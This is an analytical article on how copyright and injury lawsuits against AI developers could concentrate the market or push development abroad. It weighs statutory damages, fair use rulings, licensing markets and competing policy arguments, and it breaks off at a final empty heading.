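# Lawsuits against AI developers: effects on market concentration and relocation abroad

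## How lawsuits could change who builds AI, and where

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face lawsuits from novelists, newspapers, music publishers, film studios and people who say that a chatbot harmed them. By the end of 2025, copyright owners alone had filed more than 70 suits, according to *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, a review by the Copyright Alliance, which represents such owners. Most plaintiffs want money or want the company to stop doing something. Some people with no claim of their own hope the suits will also slow AI development or make the companies careful. A suit requires no new legislation or regulator, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

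Anyone who favours suits on those grounds should also consider how the costs would affect the industry. Suppose the suits cost AI developers many billions of dollars. If only three or four companies can pay and the rest give up, fewer people will control advanced AI and what it makes possible, an outcome usually called concentration of power. If the work moves to a country where nobody sues, development will continue without the check that lawsuits provide.

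Critics of the suits predict three effects. The first is entrenchment, a lasting gain in the position of the largest developers relative to their rivals. The largest are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The second is a higher entry barrier, a cost that new competitors must bear and that weighs less on established companies. Critics worry about this barrier for start-ups and also for open developers, which publish their model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), its training data or both. The third is relocation, which means moving training, staff or a company's legal home to another country because of legal risk. These effects may not all occur together. For example, suits might shut out every newcomer and still leave half a dozen large developers competing hard with one another.

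### What plaintiffs sue over

US judges have begun to separately examine each thing an AI developer does with a book or a song. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) distinguishes between acquiring the material, keeping it in a permanent library, using it for training, sharing files while downloading, and generating output.

Suits over acquisition concern how the developer got its copies. Anthropic and Meta both took books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books or papers in bulk. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over this conduct, not over training. Authors suing Meta now allege that the company also passed pieces of books on to other users while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

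Suits over training challenge the use of protected works to build a model, regardless of how the developer obtained them, while suits over output concern what the finished model produces. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney over its output. On 23 November 2026, the judge signalled that he would probably let them argue that the company encouraged users to make infringing pictures (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*).

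In suits over injury to users, the plaintiff claims that the product hurt somebody, for instance that a chatbot's replies contributed to a suicide, and must prove both the harm and its cause. Copyright suits have produced the biggest known payments so far, so most of the measurable evidence comes from them. Because injury claims are different from copyright claims, some of that evidence will not carry over.

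A single complaint often mixes the types. When the owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs sued Anthropic in October 2026, they claimed that collecting and storing the lyrics was infringement even if a court allowed the training. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, suggests they did so because judges have been far less willing to excuse acquiring and storing works than training on them.

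### Statutory damages

A copyright owner who wins in a US court can claim either actual losses and the infringer's profits, which need proof, or statutory damages, which need no proof of loss. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504*, the court sets statutory damages at the amount it "considers just", from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum can drop to $200 for an innocent infringer, as the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Statutory Damages* explains. Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew of it or recklessly disregarded the possibility, but the legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland found that courts often also treat defendants who merely should have known as wilful.

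The court counts works, so one infringer of one work owes one award however many separate acts of infringement there were, according to the official notes to the statute (GovInfo). The Presley owners ask for $41.1 million for infringement, which is exactly $150,000 per song. The publishers in the consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft assert 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Multiplying the number of works by the award per work gives the following.

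| Award per work | 274 songs | 10.8 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $205,500 | $8.1 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $8.2 million | $324 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $41.1 million | $1.62 trillion |

No court is going to award a trillion dollars, and the 10.8 million figure is the plaintiffs' own count. A judge could reduce that count, since all the parts of a compilation count as one work. Still, the range of possible awards makes up much of what lawyers call legal exposure, which is what a developer might have to pay because of existing or likely suits, including sums no court has yet awarded.

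The formula does not depend on the defendant's revenue or on how many people use its model. On paper, a start-up that trains on a collection of pirated books owes as much as a frontier developer that trains on the same collection, and a frontier developer that trains ten models on it still owes only one award per book. The judge's discretion softens this, because a just award may be higher for a rich company than for a poor one.

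### Fair use, and where US law on training stands

The developers' main defence in copyright cases is fair use, which under US law permits some copying of protected works without permission. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) lists the four statutory factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the work's potential market. Disputes over AI mainly concern purpose and market effect.

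When judges weigh the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work instead of standing in for it. Judge William Alsup thought training plainly was. He compared it to a person who reads books, remembers their themes and style, and writes something different, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The plaintiffs' most ambitious theory of market harm is "market dilution", the idea that a model may flood the market with competing work even if no single output copies anything. Music publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics told the court that its model Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months. Anthropic replied that the publishers could not point to a specific instance of harm, and Judge Eumi Lee questioned whether Claude's lyric-writing threatens their market, according to The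 Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*.

As of late November 2026 no US appeals court has decided whether training a generative model on protected works is fair use. Two trial judges in Northern California ruled for the developers in June 2025, on different grounds. Alsup held that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. He left open whether pirating a book solely to train on it could be fair use. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only on the evidence before him, and he warned that in many circumstances training would not qualify. In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to reject a fair use defence for AI training, in a case against ROSS Intelligence, whose legal search tool did not generate text. National Law Review's *First Federal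 Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the court set generative AI apart in a footnote. The case to watch combines a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides asked him in September for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and on 6 November he allowed 56 outside briefs (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled when Reuters reported on the case later that month, in an article Boursorama published in French as *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé*. The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that training is generally fair use. Lee heard argument in the lyrics case twice in October without deciding it, and at the second hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Atkins 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

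Fair use is a defence, so a developer benefits from it only after being sued, and usually after both sides have spent years collecting evidence. Meta won its fair use defence on training in June 2025 but was still in court a year later over its use of BitTorrent.

### Which costs grow with the company

Suits cost developers money in four ways, and each of them behaves differently as a company grows.

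Defence fees pay for lawyers, expert witnesses and the work of finding and handing over documents, and they depend mostly on how complicated the case is. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By November 2026 the consolidated case had more than 2,400 numbered docket entries, judging by the briefs that Hendrix links to, and its central question was still unresolved. A start-up facing the same claims would need much the same documents and experts. Large companies attract more suits, so their total bill is higher, but the fee for any one suit is close to a fixed cost. A small defendant's cheapest option is to settle early or shut down.

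Settlements and awards depend on the size of the claim. In copyright suits, under the damages rule, that size depends on the number of works copied, which may be similar for a tiny developer and a huge one. In injury suits it depends on how many people were hurt and how badly, and a product with hundreds of millions of users will, other things being equal, hurt more people than one with ten thousand. Injury awards should therefore grow roughly in step with a company's number of users, while awards for training data need not. A finding that copyright settlements favour big companies would be weak evidence about injury suits.

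Courts, or fear of them, may push developers to pay for licences. A flat price for a publisher's archive is a fixed cost, while a fee per user or a share of revenue grows with the buyer. It is unclear which form would prevail, or whether licensing can work on the necessary scale. The law professor Matthew Sag argues that it cannot work at the scale of the internet (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the same court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Both can be partly right, because a market can be robust for a frontier developer signing deals with the twenty biggest publishers and useless to a university group that needs text from ten million websites. An owner may also refuse to license to a competitor at any price, as the owner of Westlaw refused ROSS.

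The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) predicts that if training is not fair use, AI development would probably be open only to the largest corporations and to well-funded developers who can buy their models. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side in the OpenAI litigation, but it has an interest in the outcome because its volunteers build with open tools. It also warns that if developers got a blanket right to ignore licences, publishers would lock away more of their material. Developers could then need private deals to use that material even if the plaintiffs lose, and such deals favour companies with more money.

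The effect of uncertainty is the hardest to put a figure on. The maximum award for wilful infringement is 200 times the ordinary minimum, and Samuelson and Wheatland found little guidance in US law on where within that range an award should fall. Plaintiffs sometimes ask for more than money. The Presley owners want the court to order the destruction of unauthorised copies, including any that survive in the model's weights, which could put a company with only one model out of business. An investor who cannot estimate the loss may demand a better price or decline to invest. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that buyers and investors now check exposure over training data, along with patents and trademarks. This shows that investors ask about the risk, but not that they refuse to invest because of it. If they do refuse, the harm falls mainly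 on companies that depend on outside money, such as start-ups, rather than on companies with large profits from other products.

### Dearer for everyone, or dearer for some

Whether lawsuits entrench the largest AI companies depends on how much they cost each developer relative to its resources, not just on whether they make AI more expensive.

A developer's yearly legal cost can be written as F + vS, where S is its revenue, F is the cost that stays the same at any size, and v is the share of revenue taken by costs that grow with it. As a fraction of revenue, the cost is F/S + v. In a hypothetical case where F is $10 million and v is 2%, a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 52% of it on legal costs, and a large company with $20 billion spends 2.05%. If v doubled, as it might under a new licence fee charged on revenue, the start-up would spend 54% and the large company 4.05%. Both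 shares would rise by two percentage points, so the gap between them would stay the same. If F doubled instead, the start-up's legal costs would reach 102% of its revenue and put it out of business, while the large company's would rise only to 2.1%.

Billions of dollars in settlements are, by themselves, weak evidence that lawsuits entrench large AI developers. Lawsuits have that effect only if their costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies and last. Costs that take the same share from every company leave less money for research and computing power across the industry, which people who want AI development to slow down may welcome, but they don't entrench any company.

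Equal shares may still hurt a start-up more if it cannot borrow to cover a bad year. But plaintiffs have little reason to sue a company that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court could award. If they sue only rich companies, F is close to zero for small developers and the suits narrow the gap.

For relocation, the relevant comparison is between countries. A cost that took the same share of revenue from every American developer would not change their ranking at home. But it would put them all at a disadvantage against a developer in a country whose text and data mining exception covers AI training. Such exceptions allow copying for computational analysis.

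## The argument that legal costs protect the largest developers

The US government has become the most prominent advocate of the view that copyright suits could entrench the largest AI companies. The Department of Justice presented that view to Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September 2026, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The government is not a party to the case, but a federal statute lets the department file without the court's permission in any pending suit that touches the country's interests. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, called the filing "highly unusual". Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, considers it a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that Stein is free to ignore it.

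### The Justice Department's oligopoly claim

The department's lawyers spend most of their 20 pages arguing that training is fair use, and give competition a single paragraph. They say that if Stein wrongly rules against OpenAI, developers will need licences, and "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" to pay for them. They warn of an "oligopoly" on the training of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Old media companies own the most text, so they would collect most of the fees. Established firms would gain as both buyers and sellers of licences, and independent publishers would lose some of the help LLMs could give them in competing with the New York Times.

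The department wrote "might", which Albanese's news report changed to "likely". The department's lawyers do not estimate what licences would cost or cite any study of who could pay. In a footnote, they take no position on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible", but say it would in any case put American companies at a disadvantage to some foreign ones.

The footnote leaves a gap in the argument, because an oligopoly requires at least a few companies that can buy what they need. If licensing is impossible even for Google, a ruling against fair use would stop everyone from legally training on this text. That would not be an oligopoly, and some people who want AI to slow down would welcome it. The department also has motives besides competition. Its filing opens with the president's policy of enhancing American "global AI dominance", and a government with that aim would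 probably oppose a licensing requirement even if start-ups could easily afford one. The oligopoly claim may still be right, but the filing is advocacy and adds little evidence for it.

### Whether anyone could license enough text

*The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) makes the fullest case that licensing cannot work. Developers train leading LLMs on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), so any single book or post adds almost nothing to a model. Its fair price is close to zero, and finding its owner and agreeing terms would cost more than that. It therefore makes sense for a developer to negotiate only with companies that own large collections. OpenAI could put a value on the archive of Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker and Vogue, but not on the work of tens of thousands of separate authors.

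There are few such companies, and they don't own enough text to train a model. Sag and his co-author Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model, which implies about 47 million tokens a year. Sag adds that even that much text from the newspaper would lack the variety a general model needs.

The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) handles a similar problem in music by selling blanket licences for millions of songs and dividing the money according to what gets played. Sag thinks this would fail for AI because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output. An equivalent body would have to split its income equally among everyone who ever posted anything online, and most shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them. He compares this arrangement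 to a tax.

If Sag is right, his claim undercuts the department's argument as much as it supports it, because he claims that licensing would fail for everyone, not that it would favour the large developers. He compares licensing to a tax. A tax that barely reaches authors may be unfair to them, but whether it entrenches any developer depends on who pays it and how. *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) proposes a licence set by law under which every developer could train for a regulated fee and larger companies would pay more. In the terms of the previous section, that would turn much of F, the cost that is the same at any size, into v, the share of revenue. Start-ups would be better off than under private deals, where each buyer needs staff to negotiate, audit and integrate every contract.

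Large developers might still have an advantage if licensing were impossible, because some of them have already trained their models. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) point out in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* that established companies can pay for past copying and keep running their existing models, while a newcomer has to resolve the legal issue before it starts. That advantage depends on courts ordering payment rather than the destruction of models, and on the companies being able to pay.

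### The same bill for two developers

Suppose two developers, one with $20 million in yearly revenue and the other with $20 billion, each download the same 482,000 books from a shadow library, train a model on them and lose in court. Suppose also that every book qualifies for statutory damages. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered a similar number of books, roughly half a million, and came to about $3,000 a book.

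| Award per book | Total bill | In revenue of the $20 million developer | In revenue of the $20 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $361.5 million | 18 years | 7 days |
| $3,000 (roughly what Anthropic paid) | $1.45 billion | 72 years | 26 days |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.3 billion | 3,615 years | 3.6 years |

Both companies owe the same amount in every row, as the statutory formula implies. At the minimum, the large developer loses a week's income, while the small one owes more than it is ever likely to earn. The maximum would put the large developer in serious financial trouble too, and that risk gives it a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win.

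The table overstates the difference, because a small company that owes $361.5 million pays what it has and closes. Above a fairly low figure, the size of the award therefore no longer matters to the company.

Copyright owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Lemley and Noti-Victor expect millions of works to qualify, far fewer than the billions on which a model may train. Potential damages would still total many billions of dollars. For most web text, though, the owner would have to prove a loss, and damages would be far lower than the total above.

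A newcomer can also avoid most of this bill. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys its books may train on them. At an assumed $15 a copy, 482,000 books would cost about $7.2 million, plus scanning. That is more than a third of the small developer's yearly revenue and still an entry barrier, but investors could plausibly cover it. If other courts follow Alsup, the multi-year bills in the table will fall on companies that used pirated copies, and later entrants will know to avoid such copies. If courts instead decide that training itself needs permission, the newcomer will have to pay whatever owners ask, and nobody knows how much that would be.

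### Raising rivals' costs

The argument so far is that a large developer is better able to survive a cost. Economists also have a theory of how it might profit from one. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways of hurting a competitor. A company can cut its prices below cost until the rival gives up, but until then it loses money, and faster than the rival because it sells more. Or it can make the rival's business more expensive. The rival then produces less and the market price rises, so the company can gain immediately, even if the rival never leaves.

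They modelled an industry with one dominant company that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. The company may have to bear some of the new cost itself. The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the company's own average cost. Their set-up implies that, with the dominant company's output held constant, the price rises by

m / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × k))

where m is the increase in what it costs the small companies to serve one more customer, s is the dominant company's market share, e is the elasticity of demand (how strongly customers cut back when prices rise) and k is the same measure for how strongly the small companies expand.

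In a hypothetical example, a licence fee adds $2 a month to a small company's cost per user and $1 to the leader's. The leader has 60% of the market, e is 0.5 and k is 2. The price then rises by $1.23, and the leader earns 23 cents more per user. If customers are more sensitive to price, so that e is 2, the price rises by only 57 cents and the leader loses 43 cents per user. Whether the fee helps or hurts the leader therefore depends on how easily its customers would go without the product.

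The formula does not depend on the company's intent. In one of Salop and Scheffman's examples, taken from an analysis by Oliver Williamson, large mining employers accepted an industry-wide wage agreement that cost them money but cost their smaller rivals more, because the smaller companies relied more on labour. The effect on those rivals would have been the same whether a large employer signed only to avoid a strike or to ruin them.

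AI settlements fit the model less well than a wage agreement does because they are usually lump sums. A lump sum does not change the cost of serving one more user, so it gives small rivals no reason to raise their prices and the leader no immediate gain. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that theorists have traditionally concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. Salop and Scheffman also allow for cases where average costs rise enough that some small companies leave and others decide not to enter. A licence charged per user could therefore help the leader even if every rival stays in business, but a lump sum for past copying helps only if it removes or deters a rival, which takes more evidence to establish.

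### How a payment could change the rules for others

Lemley and Noti-Victor, both law professors, apply the theory to AI and call it "anticompetitive acquiescence". They start by asking why AI companies keep buying training licences, sometimes from owners who have not sued them, as Amazon did from the New York Times. The same companies are defending dozens of suits in which it helps them to show that no market for these licences exists, because courts increasingly count lost licence fees as harm to the work's market.

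Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that part of the explanation is that each licensing deal helps create a market that weakens everybody's fair use defence. OpenAI trained its models before it began paying for licences. A start-up that arrives once licences are normal must either pay at the outset or defend itself before a judge who knows that others pay. Lemley and Noti-Victor compare this to music streaming, where established services did not object for almost a decade to royalties they arguably did not owe. Congress then made the payments compulsory for everyone.

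They don't claim to know what the companies want. The law on training is unsettled, and a company may reasonably pay to remove the doubt, with the harm to competitors as a side benefit. They concede that this makes anticompetitive intent hard to attribute. Joy Buchanan, an economist writing on Econlib, went a little further and asked whether Anthropic had agreed to pay so much partly to protect well-funded companies from competition. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic faced possible damages large enough to put it out of business, as Peters observes in *Copyright Meets the Colossus*. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the suits, and his clients would benefit if courts disregarded existing licences.

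An exclusive licence would shut out rivals more directly. If one developer buys the only right to train on a newspaper's archive, its rivals can't license the archive at any price. The buyer may want exclusivity for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to pay for something its competitors would also have. Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, rejects Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory but thinks exclusive deals are the more lasting threat, since they would lock rivals out whatever courts decide about fair use. That seems right for paywalled archives but too strong for text that anyone can lawfully obtain, because a fair use ruling would let rivals train on that text despite the contract.

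This mechanism is specific to copyright, where one company's licensing deal can weaken another's defence. Injury suits involve no market for licences. The nearest equivalent would be a large developer settling by adopting expensive safeguards that courts then expect of everyone, much like the mandatory product standards that Salop and Scheffman mention. Such a standard might raise costs for small companies, but it might also prevent injuries.

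### Which steps have evidence

The first step, that large developers pay for content without being forced to, is well documented. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and others since July 2023. It is less clear what they are paying for. Sag notes that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue over them, so its deals with Google and OpenAI look like payments for reliable access. Other deals cover paywalled articles and news summaries in ChatGPT's answers. The Justice Department adds in its footnote that publishers can sell this kind of access whether or not training is fair use. The more of these deals that concern access, the weaker they are as evidence in court of a market for training rights, and the less a fair use ruling would reduce the advantage of being able to afford them.

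Evidence that courts treat licences as a reason to reject fair use is mixed. In the ROSS case, according to National Law Review, the Third Circuit held that the start-up's copying had usurped a fast-growing market for licensing Westlaw's legal summaries as training data. Lemley and Noti-Victor fear this step, and here the court took it against a small company. However, the summaries came from a direct competitor, and the start-up's tool did not generate text. Both California judges ruled for developers in June 2025, almost two years after the first big licensing deals became public. Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute this partly to the lack of a licensing market when the suits began. They also point to the Google Books case, in which a judge rejected a settlement that would have set up licensing for scanned books. Google later won on fair use in the Second Circuit, the appeals court that would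 review Stein's ruling.

Anthropic's settlement is a poor example of this step, despite its size. It covers conduct up to 25 August 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), and Peters notes that it gives the company no licence for the future. The payment was for pirated copies, so it is weak evidence of what a developer with lawful copies should pay.

The claim that AI developers' licensing deals are exclusive is mostly an assumption. García, writing in the same series of articles as Lemley and Noti-Victor, describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive and argues that they create "data moats". But Reddit sold access to both Google and OpenAI. García puts the News Corp deal at a reported $250 million over five years. Most start-ups couldn't match that price, but it wouldn't stop another rich company from buying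 the same archive. Peukert says more cautiously that deals can be exclusive, or nearly so through discounts and early access. Many deals have confidential terms, so outsiders can't easily check.

Peukert also argues that the advantage would last, because data loses value over time and developers must keep buying more. He cites a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without new data on users' clicks. As he acknowledges, news click data loses value unusually fast, and a language model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry stays useful for much longer. His argument is stronger for products that answer questions about current events.

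None of these writers estimates how many start-ups have given up because of licensing costs, or whether the leaders have gained more than they paid. Without both estimates, Salop and Scheffman's theory shows only that legal costs could protect the largest developers. In the invented example above, changing a single assumption turned the licence fee from a gain into a loss for the leader.

The theory also holds only if someone enforces the new rule against small companies. A precedent that everyone must license costs a start-up nothing if nobody sues it and investors don't expect anyone to. Jing expects copyright owners to leave judgment-proof start-ups alone, though she thinks this could change if owners form collective licensing bodies that can pursue many small targets cheaply. ROSS shows that a start-up can be worth suing when it competes directly with the owner. The main disagreement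 between Jing's side and Lemley and Noti-Victor's is whether small developers that don't compete directly with an owner face much risk.

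## The argument that lawsuits check the largest developers

The Justice Department predicted that paid licences would create an oligopoly, and The New York Times responded within a day. Graham James, a spokesperson for the paper, said the administration was "siding with a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had taken, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. His response implies that the oligopoly already exists and that free copying helps it.

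The Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopolies, makes a fuller version of this argument. Its brief for the news publishers in the OpenAI litigation argues that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) used similar reasoning when it told the White House not to let law-breaking become a competitive advantage. A developer that copies without asking saves money and months of negotiation, and a rival that waits for permission falls behind, so the rival has a reason to copy too. If a lawsuit makes the first company pay, that reason gets weaker.

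### Plaintiffs choose defendants who can pay

Plaintiffs usually prefer to sue defendants with money. Class-action lawyers have an extra reason to, since they usually earn a share of what they recover. When David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote about the copyright suits in autumn 2025, the defendants he listed were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. If nobody sues small developers because they couldn't pay a judgment, the suits narrow the gap between them and the leaders.

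How much a lawsuit narrows the largest developers' lead depends on whether the payment matches what the company gained by copying. If a developer gained a hypothetical $5 billion head start by copying early and later settled for $1.5 billion, it would keep most of the gain and still have the model. The Open Markets Institute told the White House that when companies misuse people's data, making them delete the data and the resulting algorithms can work better than a fine. But in a copyright case, such an order would be hardest on a start-up with a single model, so the harshest remedies may be the worst ones for small developers, if anyone sues them.

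This part of the argument should also apply to suits over injuries to users. The institute's other points concern the copying of text and have no obvious counterpart in injury suits.

### What free copying is worth to a company with computing power

A right to copy the whole web is worth most to a company that can afford to train on all of it. A university group with enough computing power to train on one-hundredth of the web gains little from permission to copy the rest. According to the Open Markets Institute's submission, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together hold two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and Nvidia holds 90% of the market for graphics chips. On this view, free text makes the resources that the largest companies already control more valuable.

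This shows that free text preserves the leaders' advantage, but not that it increases it, because start-ups save money on text too. Paid text would narrow the gap only if its price rose with the size of the buyer or the amount of text used. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) adds in a footnote that licensing may not be the largest cost for smaller developers, who also have to pay for computing power. If computing power is the main barrier, neither side's preferred copyright rule would much change who can train a frontier model.

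The largest companies also hold data that nobody else can get. In *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch, who directs the Open Markets Institute's centre for journalism, argues that their advantage comes more from combining data across several markets and stages of AI development than from any single dataset. For example, she writes in *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) that publishers cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI products without becoming harder to find in its search engine. Google therefore gets access that another developer might have to buy.

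A ruling against fair use would not necessarily end Google's advantage over start-ups in getting publishers' work. Publishers could legally refuse to license their work to Google, but they would still depend on it for readers and might accept worse terms from it than from a start-up. If Congress instead set one price for every developer, Google would have to pay it too.

### Whether small developers could buy what the largest take

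*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, an April 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Radsch and Karina Montoya, divides the market for AI content into three tiers. According to the institute's summary, *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, the tiers are a few large deals between major developers and major publishers, a layer of new marketplaces, and a majority of publishers and creators who get nothing.

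The marketplaces matter most to small developers. Many marketplaces charge AI companies each time a bot reads a page. Others try to measure how much each source contributed to an AI system's answer and pay accordingly. A start-up could in principle buy from hundreds of publishers this way without negotiating with any of them. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said even OpenAI has only a couple of people making deals with publishers.

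She also argued that unclear law gives cautious customers a reason to buy from the largest companies, which may be the best argument on this side. Microsoft and Google can afford to indemnify their customers, which means covering their costs if somebody sues over the AI's output. Small AI companies cannot make that promise or afford the legal risk of training on unlicensed data. A licence would let a small company offer some of the same security at a known price.

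Radsch concluded that "we need a lot more lawsuits". Sellers struggle to charge for something that buyers can take for free, and the institute reports that the rate at which AI bots bypass websites' voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. She cites the precedent of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts shut down and licensed music services later replaced. But Napster was itself a small company, so the example fits poorly with her hope that lawsuits will help small companies.

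The evidence that this market would help small developers has weaknesses. Radsch and Montoya drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, nearly all of whom sell content or help others sell it. That list does not include small AI developers, who would be the buyers. Some marketplaces also keep 30% to 50% of the payments they handle. Microsoft and Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of the world's internet traffic, have opened their own marketplaces, and Radsch worries that such large companies will buy the start-ups or deprive them of investment.

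The marketplaces are also better suited to retrieval, where a chatbot fetches current articles to answer a question, than to training general models. Radsch says many publishers have given up on being paid for training and concentrate on retrieval. A start-up that builds a legal or medical assistant on somebody else's model could use a marketplace this way. But a newcomer training a general model needs trillions of words from millions of owners, and Sag's objection that nobody can license text on that scale still applies. The marketplaces could therefore increase competition among products that use AI without adding any frontier developers.

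Radsch acknowledged part of this problem on the same call. She warned against a licensing system that entrenches "big AI" and suggested heavier duties for companies above a certain size, like those the European Union already imposes on very large online platforms.

### What the Copyright Office concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office heard from both sides before it wrote its 2025 report. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made much the same argument that the Justice Department would make in 2026. R Street, a think tank, added that companies that already held large amounts of data might also be able to compete. ASCAP, the music licensing body, replied that it already licenses everyone from the largest streaming services to neighbourhood businesses, and that grants or public funding could help small developers pay. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive, proposed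 that developers share revenue with copyright owners and pay nothing upfront, which he said small companies were already doing.

The office accepted the entrenchment side's main factual claim, writing that licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets" and that the effect grows with the number of works. But it did not think this should change the fair use analysis, and it considered large companies' use of their position to shut out rivals a matter for antitrust law and the agencies that enforce it. The office relied on comments rather than measurements, so its agreement adds only a little to the evidence for entrenchment.

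Its view of fair use would nevertheless be more lenient towards some small developers. It thought that non-commercial research was likely to be fair use if the model could not reproduce parts of the works, and that copying from pirate sources to make competing material was unlikely to be fair use when licences were reasonably available. This would protect many university groups but not commercial start-ups, which get no allowance for being small.

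Developers can build some AI tools with licensed or public domain material. Commenters pointed the office to Adobe's and Getty's image generators and to two music generators, Boomy and Stability AI's Stable Audio. All four make pictures or music, fields in which one company can own or license a large catalogue, so they are weak evidence that developers could build general language models the same way.

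### Why the largest developers fight the suits

The largest developers are not relaxed about legal costs, though they should be if those costs protect them. OpenAI is still fighting the New York Times and publicises its court filings on a page titled *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

Dayen describes a letter to the White House from the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The group estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion under copyright law and called this "an existential risk". It asked for legislation limiting damages and for the president to order the Justice Department to support the developers in court, which the department did for OpenAI the following September. Companies don't usually lobby against rules that benefit them, so the letter suggests that these backers expect copyright liability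 to hurt them.

The best reply is that a company can oppose a cost that hurts its rivals more. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year and its only rival earns $100 million. A new licensing requirement costs the leader $2 billion a year and the rival $150 million. The rival closes, and its customers bring the leader another $100 million a year in profit. The leader is still $1.9 billion a year worse off, so it will lobby hard against the requirement even though the requirement eliminates its only competitor.

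Lobbying is therefore good evidence about whether a company expects to lose money, and it counts against the stronger claim from Salop and Scheffman's theory, that leaders would profit from these costs. It is not evidence against entrenchment, because a company can lose money and still gain ground on its rivals. OpenAI would also pay for past copying now, while any benefit from discouraging newcomers would come later and be shared with Google and the other survivors.

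Small developers might be expected to ask for a licensing market if it would help them, but the Copyright Office's footnotes list Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, among those who warned that required licences would entrench the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which has several AI start-ups in its portfolio, funds the Chamber of Progress. Opposition from start-ups doesn't rule out that licensing would help them compete, because a start-up may prefer free text even if paying for text would hurt its larger rivals more.

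Some opponents of the suits have reasons unrelated to market share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not competition between creative works. The Chamber of Progress also signed the brief, but that alone does not show that the argument is a cover for Google's interests.

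In its letter, the Chamber asked for a limit on damages, which would protect small defendants too. A large developer asking Congress for nearly the opposite, a licence that every new company had to buy, would be stronger evidence of a plan to shut out newcomers.

### Licences designed to spare newcomers

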